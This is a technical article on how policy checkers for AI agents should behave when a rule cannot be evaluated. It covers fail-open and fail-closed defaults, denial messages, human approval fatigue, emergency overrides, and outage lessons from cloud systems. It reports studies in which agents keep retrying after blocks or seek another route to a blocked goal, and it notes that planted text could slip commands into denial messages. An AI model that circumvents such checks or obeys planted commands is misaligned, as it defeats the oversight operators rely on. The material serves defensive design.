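| Information to preserve | All pending requests | All pending requests and every refund paid |

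Both versions fit the wording, so SC-24 requires the agency to decide in advance and write the decision down, but not to fail closed. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces guidance that a known safe state helps prevent failures that injure people or destroy property. If the action is a safety shutdown, that would be a reason to let it run.

SI-17, "Fail-safe Procedures", also lets the organisation decide which failures to cover and which procedures to follow. The guidance in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* gives lost communication between critical components as an example of a failure, which would cover a gateway that can't reach its policy engine. The procedures include alerting operators and telling them what to do next, such as restarting the system, shutting down processes, contacting someone or doing nothing.

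AC-25, "Reference Monitor", is named after the mechanism Anderson described in 1972. It supports failing closed more directly, because a reference monitor must check every attempt. If the engine is down and the gateway lets calls through, those calls have bypassed the monitor. The requirement helps less with the $180 refund, where the monitor has run and evaluated two of the three rules. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a checker is most likely to be missing facts.

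The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies, but its Articles 14 and 15 cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit the system's weaknesses, which fits Microsoft's concern about errors that attackers cause on purpose.

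These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Neither the NIST controls nor the two articles mention a rule that a checker can't evaluate. A regulator could argue that a high-risk system isn't resilient to faults if it fails open. The company could answer that a system isn't resilient either if it stops working whenever a lookup fails. Until a court or a technical standard settles the point, a company can probably protect itself best by writing down why it chose its default for each kind of action.

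Other laws can require the action that the check blocks. EU consumer law, for example, gives a shop 14 days to refund a customer who withdraws from an online purchase. Blocking the refund for an afternoon would not break this rule, but leaving it in an unread queue for three weeks could.

### Advice without legal force

The advice closest to this problem comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks for web applications. The 2025 edition added a category (Secure Code Warrior, *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, 2025) called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*). An application has this weakness if it fails to prevent an unusual situation, fails to notice it, or responds badly or not at all. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide to the release candidate, the category groups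 24 known types of weakness and includes failing open. Many of these weaknesses, such as a missing check on a parameter, were previously treated as code quality problems.

A prohibition that never takes effect because the hold status is missing seems to fit this description well. OWASP's list has no legal force of its own, though a customer might write it into a contract.

However, OWASP uses "fail closed" in a slightly different sense, which Secure Code Warrior explains as undoing the whole transaction when one part goes wrong. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order and then proposes the refund, which the checker blocks. The checker has failed closed in the usual sense, but the customer has neither the goods nor the money. In OWASP's sense, the shop would also have to restore the order. No checker can meet this stricter demand if an earlier step was sending an email, because that can't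 be undone.

NIST is working on advice for agents. Its planned overlays adapt controls from the general catalogue to particular uses of AI, and the proposed uses include systems with one agent and systems with several. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls, so an overlay for agents could fill in the blanks in SC-24 and state what should happen when a checker gets no answer. That would be more useful to a developer than the current control, though one default for every agent would run into the freezer problem.

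Singapore already has guidance on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it at the World Economic Forum in January, and IMDA, the government's media development authority, issued version 1.5 in May as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The first of its four parts covers assessing and limiting an agent's risks. A company would naturally work out b and h for each tool at that stage, before choosing a default. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May version added case studies and advice on topics including automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. This bias would raise e for anyone a checker asks to approve an action.

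Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build the agents or use someone else's, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A shop that bought its checker from a vendor should find out whether it blocks an action by default when it cannot evaluate a rule, because the shop may have to answer for the refunds that the checker lets through.

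## What happens after an action is blocked

Suppose the shop has repaired its rules, so the checker now blocks the $180 refund until the fraud service replies. The customer still has a cracked coffee machine, and the agent hasn't finished its task. The enforcement point sends the model a denial instead of the refund service's reply, and the agent's loop continues.

### Choosing the next step

The best next step depends on why the rule had no answer:

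| Next step | Causes it suits | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Return a reason so that the agent can revise | A wrong type or a missing argument | Helps if the amount arrived as "180 dollars", but the agent can't supply the hold status |
| Fetch the fact and retry | A missing or stale fact, a timeout, a lost connection | The checker queries the fraud service again |
| Substitute a safer action | A fact that stays missing, or a vague term | The agent records a pending refund, which pays nothing until the account is clear |
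| Continue with read-only tools | An outage that affects only some rules | The agent looks up the order and drafts a reply |
| Escalate to a person | A vague term, conflicting rules, an unrecognised tool | An employee phones the fraud team |
| Stop | A broken rule, an unknowable consequence, or no safe route left | The agent tells the customer that the refund has not gone through |

Retrying works only for some faults. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) tests how agents handle faults in their tools. Its simplest agent recovered from none of the timeouts, while two agents that could repair their calls recovered from about half. Each of the three completed only a quarter of the tasks overall.

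The checker can safely repeat a lookup, but repeating a payment is riskier. If a shop's refund service times out after the checker has allowed a refund, the money may already have moved. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that prevents the shop from paying twice by recording each call before it runs and not automatically retrying one whose outcome is unknown.

A program can sometimes find a safer substitute for a blocked call by itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by a call's argument values and searched for a similar call that the rules allowed. They found one for 88 of the denials, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the program redirected a refund to the order's original payment method. The agents never received these substitutes, because the search ran after their conversations had ended. This method can't find a substitute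 for the $180 refund, since no change to its arguments would reveal the account's status. A substitute can also change what the customer gets. Cutting a $700 refund to $500 satisfies R1 but leaves the customer $200 short, so the agent should ask first.

Read-only tools are useful when the task is mainly to find information. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% in the telephone-company tasks, which rarely require changes. If the whole policy engine is down, nothing can evaluate the rules for read-only tools, so the enforcement point needs a fixed list of permitted ones.

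The system should also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code's judge returns each denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents sometimes seek another route to a blocked goal. The checker therefore has to cover every route.

### How often agents recover from a denial

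Sankar and colleagues also tested whether explaining a block helps. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench under three conditions: without a checker, with a checker that only reported that a call had not run, and with one that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No checker | Denial only | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
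| Blocked calls | | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

The explanation reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirement. The two-point gain in completed tasks over a denial without one could be due to chance. The 9.1% figure understates how well the agents handled denials, because the right response to many denials is to abandon the action and finish the task another way.

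Those denials came mostly from broken rules. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the shop's, in which a safety check is temporarily unavailable. Agents had to edit files, upload reports or query databases, and each task required a safeguard first, such as a backup or a scan. The researchers made the first three calls to the safeguard fail, and a gate blocked the action until the agent had met the requirement. One version of the gate gave a generic refusal, and the other added trusted guidance on how to meet the requirement another way. The agents had the same tools in both versions.

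When guidance replaced a generic refusal, GPT-4o mini safely completed 21 of 33 tasks, up from 9 of 35, although this improvement is uncertain because its confidence interval reaches zero. DeepSeek Flash safely completed all 35 tasks, up from 28 of 36. DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well without guidance, and Qwen Plus improved less. In one database task, the agent got stuck after the generic refusal, but with guidance it found an equivalent access check and a restricted read-only view of the data. Ma and colleagues treat stopping as the correct result when no safe route remains.

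*Permission Denied* (2026) shows that coding agents can keep trying after they are blocked. Under a strict policy derived from NIST's controls, a third of 2,051 trials included at least one denial. Trials with denials of outside network access averaged 10.5 of them, while trials with denials of system privileges averaged 1.4. On tasks that the policy affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. This doesn't prove that the blocks caused the failures, since a struggling agent may try more actions.

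### Soteria plans a permitted route first

A denial can come too late if earlier actions have already led the agent into a dead end. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this by having the agent write a plan, which a program verifies before the first tool call. They begin by translating a company's policy into logical formulas, with a language model's help and a manual check. One airline rule requires the agent to confirm that no flight in a booking has already departed before it cancels the booking:

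∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every cancellation c must follow an earlier check c′ on the same booking, and that check must have returned true. Soteria then works as follows:

1. A model writes a plan made of steps, tool calls and conditions that choose between branches. It can reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
2. Dafny, a program verifier, tests whether every call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the formulas.
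3. If a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
4. The agent works from a list of the remaining steps but may depart from it.
5. A monitor compares each proposed call with the calls so far and blocks any call that would break a formula.
6. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for another branch in the plan. If there is none, it has to work out its own way forward.

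Suppose a draft plan has the agent look up a booking and cancel it if it was made within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because it doesn't check whether the flight has departed. If the agent later skips this check, the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing step. The agent can then run the check and propose the cancellation again.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, a judge model called NeMo Guardrails, and another monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formula. Each cell shows the best of these four baselines, then Soteria, in per cent:

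| Agent's model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Agents under Soteria broke no formulas, but this was almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforced the same formulas that He and colleagues used for scoring. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

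Part of Soteria's lead disappears if violations are ignored. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini then completed 60% of tasks, the same as Soteria. On Toolathlon, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2%, well above Soteria's 18.6%. The retail gain for Opus is more convincing, since the unguarded agent completed only 53.5% even by this measure. That agent often gathered all the facts and then gave up, handing 23 tasks to a person. The plan specified which change to make and when.

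Most of the compliance came from the monitor. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor committed 12 violations and succeeded 50% of the time. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised success to 60%. Sub-plans made verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The number of planning attempts also matters. In five repeat runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria reduced the cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43.

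These tests measured recovery from rule violations but not from missing information. The shop's plan could have a branch for each reply from the fraud service, issuing the refund if the account is clear and refusing it if the account is on hold. Dafny would accept this plan if the description of the fraud service listed only those two replies. If the description also listed "no reply", Dafny would reject the plan because it could get stuck. The model would then have to add a third branch, such as one that queues the refund. The developer therefore has to describe how each tool can fail as well as what it returns when it works.

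### What the denial message should contain

The agent needs to know that the action did not run, whether a rule forbade it or could not be evaluated, and what it can do next. If the agent can't tell a forbidden action from a failed evaluation, it might tell a customer that the shop has refused a refund when the rule was never evaluated. Sankar and colleagues' messages list the failed rules, any evaluation errors and the supporting evidence, followed by a plain-language hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Nobody verifies the hint, so a badly worded one can mislead the agent even when the decision to block is right.

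A detailed message can also reveal too much. The agent is talking to the customer and may repeat whatever it receives. If the message mentions a fraud hold, a fraudster learns that the shop is suspicious. If it gives the exact score that triggers a hold, the fraudster learns how to stay below it. The shop can send the agent a short message and keep the details in a log that the agent can't read:

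| | Message to the agent | Log for employees |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The refund did not run | The full tool call, with the time |
| Reason | An account check got no reply; no rule was broken | R2 had no answer because the fraud service timed out |
| Next step | Wait for the automatic retry and do not resubmit | Retry for two minutes, then queue for review |
| For the customer | The refund is waiting for a routine check | The wording that the customer received |

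The checker should build the message it returns to the agent from fixed phrases. If it copied text from the blocked call or from another service's error, it could pass the model commands that an attacker had planted there.

It is hard to know how much detail a denial should include. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that blocked without giving a reason, so they acknowledge that explanations may account for part of the rise in completed tasks. Sankar and colleagues had a judge model look for breaches of the full written policy, including parts that their rules did not cover. It flagged 5.6% of conversations when denials came without explanations and 6.5% when they came with them, a difference that could be chance. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of giving explanations to ordinary customers, but it is weak evidence about a fraudster who studies the refusals.

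### Why people approve by habit

If a person had to review every action whose rules couldn't be evaluated, they would soon run out of attention. AWS warns that relying on human approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The high rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

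Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the testers were wrong far more often than the reviewer in the earlier cost comparison, who was wrong 2% of the time. If a reviewer approved 86% of bad invoices and every good one, the expected cost of asking about the supplier's invoice would be about $874 instead of $68, only slightly less than that of paying it without asking.

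Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those cases, users approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to decide.

The simplest remedy is to ask users for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox without asking. Developers can also have the agent ask for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, though they may often do so because they want different work, not because they think the plan is unsafe. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found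 that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, a judge model that users may have little control over.

For the prompts that remain, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction, flagging hasty approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. The shop could also test its reviewers by adding a few fake refunds to the queue, each to an account on hold, and counting how many they catch.

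### What a reviewer needs to see

Many approval prompts show the reviewer one line of code and ask for a yes or no. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain summary of the action, the reasons behind it and whether it can be undone, then letting the reviewer approve, reject or modify it. The checker must test a modified action again, because the reviewer can also make mistakes, such as typing a wrong amount.

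When a rule has no answer, the reviewer needs to see what is missing. For the refund, the screen could look like this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $180 for order 12345 to the original card |
| Confirmed by the checker | The amount is within the limit, and the order is 30 days old |
| Missing | Whether the account is on fraud hold |
| Claimed by the agent | The coffee machine arrived cracked |
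| If the refund is wrong | The shop will probably not recover the money |
| If nobody answers by 5 p.m. | The refund stays blocked, and the customer gets an update |

The approval prompt should show the agent's explanation separately from confirmed facts, since the explanation might be mistaken or come from planted text. The prompt should also be neutral. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses prompts that describe an action without recommending approval.

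A reviewer can help only if they know or can find out something the checker doesn't know. If the employee can't access the fraud service either, their approval is a guess. It would be better to give the queue to someone on the fraud team, who could check several accounts at once.

### When nobody answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the agent should pause if nobody responds, and the approval screen should make this clear. When Claude Code runs without a screen and reaches its limit on denials, it ends the process because it can't ask anyone. Ending the process is safe for most coding tasks but would be a poor choice when a customer is waiting.

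The shop should save the task so that the agent can resume it later. If nobody has replied after an hour, it can send the request to a second employee, and at the end of the day it can cancel the request and tell the customer. If someone approves the refund at 4 p.m., the checker must evaluate the rules again before the refund is paid. The shop should normally treat no reply as a refusal. For an action where waiting is more dangerous than acting, such as the engineer's visit to the freezer, the company can decide in advance that the action runs if nobody objects within ten minutes.

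### Emergency overrides

An override lets one blocked action run even though the checker has not approved it. For example, a manager might decide to pay even though nobody can reach the fraud team. If the manager phones the team and learns that the account is clear, this is not an override, because the manager has supplied the missing fact and the checker can evaluate R2.

Before an emergency arises, the shop should name the people who may grant overrides. The agent must never be one of them, and an employee who would benefit from a payment should not grant an override for it. For a large sum, the shop could require two people. The override should set aside only the rule that could not be evaluated, so that a manager who overrides R2 for a $180 refund doesn't also lift the $500 limit.

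Sankar and colleagues tie each customer confirmation to one exact action, much like the single-use grants in EBL-Core. The same design would suit overrides, which could also expire after, say, 15 minutes. The enforcement point must be able to verify an override without the policy engine, or overrides will fail during the outages they are meant for.

Claude Code has some rules that its judge is designed never to waive, such as a ban on sending secrets to outsiders. To go ahead with an action that one of these rules blocks, a user must run the command personally or switch out of auto mode. Running the command personally is the narrower exception, because switching modes also removes the judge from later actions until the user switches back.

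The record of an override should include who requested it, who granted it, the exact action, the rule that could not be evaluated, the reason, the expiry time and the outcome. The agent must not be able to edit this record, and someone other than the person who granted the override should review it the next day. If managers override R2 every Monday morning because the fraud service restarts then, the shop should change the restart time.

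## Outages and delays caused by a checker that fails closed

When the fraud service restarts on a Monday morning, one manager can clear the blocked refunds by hand. The same fault is much more disruptive when an agent takes dozens of actions per task and the checker needs several services for each action, because an outage in any of those services can stop the work.

### How small failure rates add up

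Suppose the checker needs five services before it can allow an action: the login service, the order database, the fraud service, the store of running totals and the policy engine. Each is available 99.9% of the time, and a task takes 50 actions. The chance that all five reply for one action is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. The whole task needs 250 replies, and the chance of getting them all is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, so about 22% of tasks will be missing at least one reply.

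The share changes quickly with the length of the task and the quality of the services:

| Availability of each service | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

These figures assume that each lookup fails independently, but real failures cluster. If outages last for hours and a task takes ten minutes, most tasks have either no failures or a failure at every step. Only about 0.5% of tasks are then affected, but each loses all 50 actions, so the average is still about one blocked action for every four tasks. If the five services also share a data centre and always fail together, the share of tasks affected falls to 0.1%.

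When failures are scattered, retrying each failed lookup once cuts the share of affected tasks from 22% to about 0.025%, because both attempts would have to fail. A long outage needs a different remedy, because a retry a second later would also fail.

AWS's *Availability with dependencies* says that multiplying availabilities gives only a rough order of magnitude. The calculation still shows that a system with fewer dependencies fails less often. If the shop's rules needed three services instead of five, the 22% would fall to 14%.

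An article in ACM Queue (2017) defines a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service that relies on it. Failing closed makes every service the rules rely on a critical dependency of the agent. Google's internal rule of thumb is that a critical dependency needs one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. For refunds to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, the fraud service would need to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour. If the checker fails open, the fraud service is no longer a critical dependency, but the shop pays some refunds unchecked.

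### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Two large outages in 2025 began when programs that check requests crashed. Neither outage involved AI agents or was caused by a rule designed to deny requests.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from a company whose web checkout suffered in the first outage, reproduces Google's full report:

1. Google passes outside requests to its cloud services through a program named Service Control, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region has its own copy of the program and its own policy database, but a policy change reaches all of them within seconds.
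2. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The release revealed no fault, because the faulty code would run only after a particular kind of policy change.
3. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the databases. The new code could not handle blanks, so Service Control went into a loop of crashes in every region.
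4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had come with a "red button" to turn it off, and they finished applying this everywhere within 40 minutes of the start.
5. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Existing streaming and infrastructure resources were not directly affected, according to the trade publication BTW Media.

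Google recovered by bypassing the offending quota check, in effect failing open on that check, according to its preliminary statement, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces. It then promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that Service Control can keep serving requests when one check breaks.

Failing open seems a good trade-off for quotas, because the worst likely result is that a customer exceeds its allowance for an hour. But Google's promise does not distinguish quota checks from authorisation checks, which Service Control also performs, and failing open on authorisation could give a stranger access to private data.

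### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic to its customers' sites and filters out attacks on the way. Its firewall tests each request against sets of rules. Cloudflare (2025) gives this account of the outage:

1. Engineers were increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could hold for analysis, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in the React web framework. They released this change gradually.
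2. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off. For this second change, they used a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds.
3. The setting applied a killswitch, made for disabling faulty rules quickly, to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. Nobody had used the killswitch on that type of rule before.
4. The software skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. They did not exist, so the software hit an error and returned an error page to the visitor.
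5. The change took full effect at 08:48 UTC. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers had restored all traffic by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the start.

The fault hit customers who used both Cloudflare's managed rules and an older version of its proxy. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare served. The bug had been in the code for years.

Cloudflare promised to stop dropping requests when a configuration file is corrupt or out of range. The software would instead log the error and either return to a known good state or pass the traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let the customer choose between failing open and failing closed.

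Cloudflare's 2026 completion report describes a slightly more cautious design, in which a service that receives unreadable configuration keeps the last version that worked ("fail stale"). If no such version exists, the service fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection or no service would be worse. Cloudflare also built Snapstone, which releases configuration gradually and reverses a change if monitoring detects trouble. By Cloudflare's own assessment, this work would have prevented the December outage and a longer one in November.

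### Which lessons apply to agents

In both outages, one missing value stopped far more than the check that needed it. Failing closed on a rule causes much less disruption if the agent's policy engine keeps running when the rule fails and can still allow or block the actions that the rule does not cover.

Agents could cause a surge like the one after Google's restart. If 1,000 agents all retry their blocked refunds when the fraud service returns, they could bring it down again. Each agent should wait a random time before retrying, chosen from a range that grows after every failed attempt. This method is called randomised exponential backoff, and Google had not built it into Service Control's restarts.

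The off switch also needs testing on every type of rule. Google's switch ended its outage, while Cloudflare's killswitch started one.

The two companies' promises to fail open are weaker evidence that an agent's checker should do the same. Both companies carry so much ordinary traffic that blocking all of it causes widespread disruption. Neither company's account includes an estimate of what failing open would have let through. In Cloudflare's case, 25 minutes of unfiltered traffic might have exposed sites that had not yet fixed the React flaw. An agent that transfers money handles less ordinary traffic, and each wrong action does more harm.

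### Kubernetes lets the operator choose for each check

Kubernetes is a system for running programs on a group of machines called a cluster. Anyone who wants to start, change or delete something in the cluster sends a request to its API server. Before carrying out the request, the API server can send it to an admission webhook, a separate program that allows or rejects it. The API server is the enforcement point, and the webhook is the policy engine.

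Operators set each webhook to "Fail" or "Ignore", the same two settings that the engine in *Failure policy* offers for each policy. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, "Fail" is again the default, and the setting applies when the webhook returns an error or times out, not when it rejects the request.

Operators can also write simple rules that run inside the API server, which removes the network call. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends this where possible. The server may still be unable to evaluate a rule, for example if the rule reads a limit from a separate record that nobody has created.

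According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, an operator can choose "Allow" or "Deny" for when the record is missing, but "Deny" only applies the rule's general failure setting. If that setting is "Ignore", the request goes through even though the operator chose "Deny".

### When a check blocks its own repair

A webhook often runs in the cluster it protects, in a pod, which is the unit Kubernetes uses to run programs. Kubebuilder's *Webhook bootstrap problem* describes a webhook that has to approve new pods, including its own. The webhook can't approve its own pod because it hasn't started yet.

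This can also happen to a webhook that has been running well. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)* describes an incident with the policy checker Kyverno. The operators ran two copies on different machines, but by chance both machines were in the same failure domain, a group that a single fault can take down. When that group failed, Kubernetes tried to start two replacements, but the API server blocked them because no copy of Kyverno was running to approve them.

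An upgrade at Jetstack, part of the security company Venafi, led to a wider outage on a cluster that many teams shared. The engineers had set up Open Policy Agent as a webhook. One of the upgraded API servers had to update a system record before it could start, but the update timed out because the webhook did not respond. The server kept restarting, which made the API unreliable, so the cluster's machines could not report that they were healthy. An automatic repair service then repeatedly destroyed and recreated the machines, and every team lost service. The engineers recovered by deleting the webhook.

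They had completed the same upgrade on another cluster earlier that day. Afterwards, they limited the webhook to the two resource types their policy covered and added a probe that restarts Open Policy Agent when it stops responding.

They could delete the webhook because Kubernetes does not run webhooks on requests to change webhook settings, so a broken check cannot block its own removal. But anyone with enough rights can also delete a working security check. Kubernetes (2026) describes an experimental alternative in version 1.36 that loads rules from files on the API server's disk. These rules can prevent people from deleting other checks through the API, and an operator can still fix a bad rule by editing its file. This requires trusting everyone who can write to that disk.

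An agent's checker needs a similar route for repairs. If a policy engine must approve a coding agent's commands, an engineer cannot use that agent to restart the engine when it is down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both its outages, the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. By 2026 the company had built backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people.

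### Delays when nothing is broken

The check takes little time when ordinary code does it. AgentSpec's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate, which adds at most 0.15 seconds to a task with 50 actions. Kubernetes advises that webhooks should typically reply within milliseconds, but this is not a measurement.

*Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (Kanno, 2025) includes logs of two test refunds that passed through AWS's gateway. According to the timestamps, one request took 592 milliseconds and the other took 300, including the refund tool's own work. In a separate trace, the policy step has the same recorded start and end time, so it was probably very short. Two requests to a test tool can't show how the gateway performs under load.

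Checks take far longer when a service hangs, because the checker waits until the call times out. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds for a webhook by default, and operators can set the limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. If one service hangs and every action in a 50-action task waits the full 10 seconds, the task takes over eight minutes longer. If five services hang, each action waits 50 seconds when the checker calls them one after another, but only 10 when it calls them all at once.

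Failing open doesn't remove this delay, because the API server still has to wait before it can ignore the webhook. A shorter time limit reduces the delay but cuts off some slow answers. If the fraud service usually replies in 200 milliseconds but sometimes takes three seconds, a two-second limit would block some legitimate refunds even when nothing is down. The checker can avoid repeated waits by marking the service as down after a few timeouts and testing it again every minute, but it could then miss answers for up to a minute after the service recovers.

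### Trying rules without enforcing them

A log-only trial can find a faulty rule before it blocks anyone. The policy feature in AWS's gateway has been generally available since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator can set one rule to log-only and leave the others in force (AWS, *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*). The engine evaluates the new rule on real requests and counts how often it would have changed the decision. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule should not block current traffic.

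The rule does not block anything during the trial. Kanno set the whole gateway to log-only and requested a refund of $2,000, twice the limit. The test tool reported success, and the ordinary logs looked the same as those for a permitted refund. Only the trace contained the word "DENY". A team that forgets to end its trial may not notice that its rules are not being enforced.

A trial also gives little information about outages if the fraud service replied to every request that week. The shop still has to run the test that deletes facts, this time on copies of the logged requests.

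### Releasing rules in stages

The operator can then enforce the rule for a small group and extend it if nothing goes wrong. For webhooks that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends starting in a test area of the cluster with the failure setting on "Ignore". Cloudflare sends changes to some services to its free customers first. If a change to the system that runs customers' code were faulty, Cloudflare expects it would now break traffic for only a small share of customers before automatic monitoring reversed it.

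Staged rollouts have to include data as well as code. Google released its new code region by region, but the blank policy that crashed the code reached every region within seconds. A company that tests a new version of its policy engine on 5% of its agents should also test a new list of blocked accounts, or a change to a fact's format, on 5% of them first.

Staged release delays the new rule for the remaining agents, which matters most when the rule is a response to an attack. Cloudflare had good reason to want fast changes, since both of its outages followed updates meant to protect customers. An operator could keep a faster route for urgent prohibitions, with shorter pauses between stages, and use it rarely. The first group to receive a rule bears most of the risk, so it should not consist of the agents that run safety equipment.

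### Keeping the last good rules

If a new policy file is broken, the checker can keep using the old one. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes this behavior for its experimental file-based rules. The API server tests each changed file before using it. If the file is invalid, the server logs the error and keeps the previous rules. However, the server will not start if any rule file is invalid at startup, because it would then run without the expected rules.

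Old rules can permit what the new ones were meant to stop. Suppose the shop discovers a fraud scheme and lowers its refund limit from $500 to $200, but the new file contains a typo. The checker keeps allowing refunds of up to $500, and an employee who saw the file save correctly may believe the lower limit is in force, so the checker must alert someone when it rejects a file. For a change this urgent, the shop might prefer to block all refunds above $200 by hand until the file loads.

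This method also protects only against rules the checker can recognise as broken. A refund limit of $5 instead of $500 is still a valid rule, so the checker would load it and block nearly every refund.

### Reusing facts for a limited time

The checker can keep copies of facts as well as rules. If it saves each account's hold status for 15 minutes after looking it up, it can check only those accounts during a short outage of the fraud service. Most customers ask for a refund once, so the checker would have no saved status for them. It would be more useful to copy the whole list of held accounts every few minutes and let each copy expire after 15 minutes.

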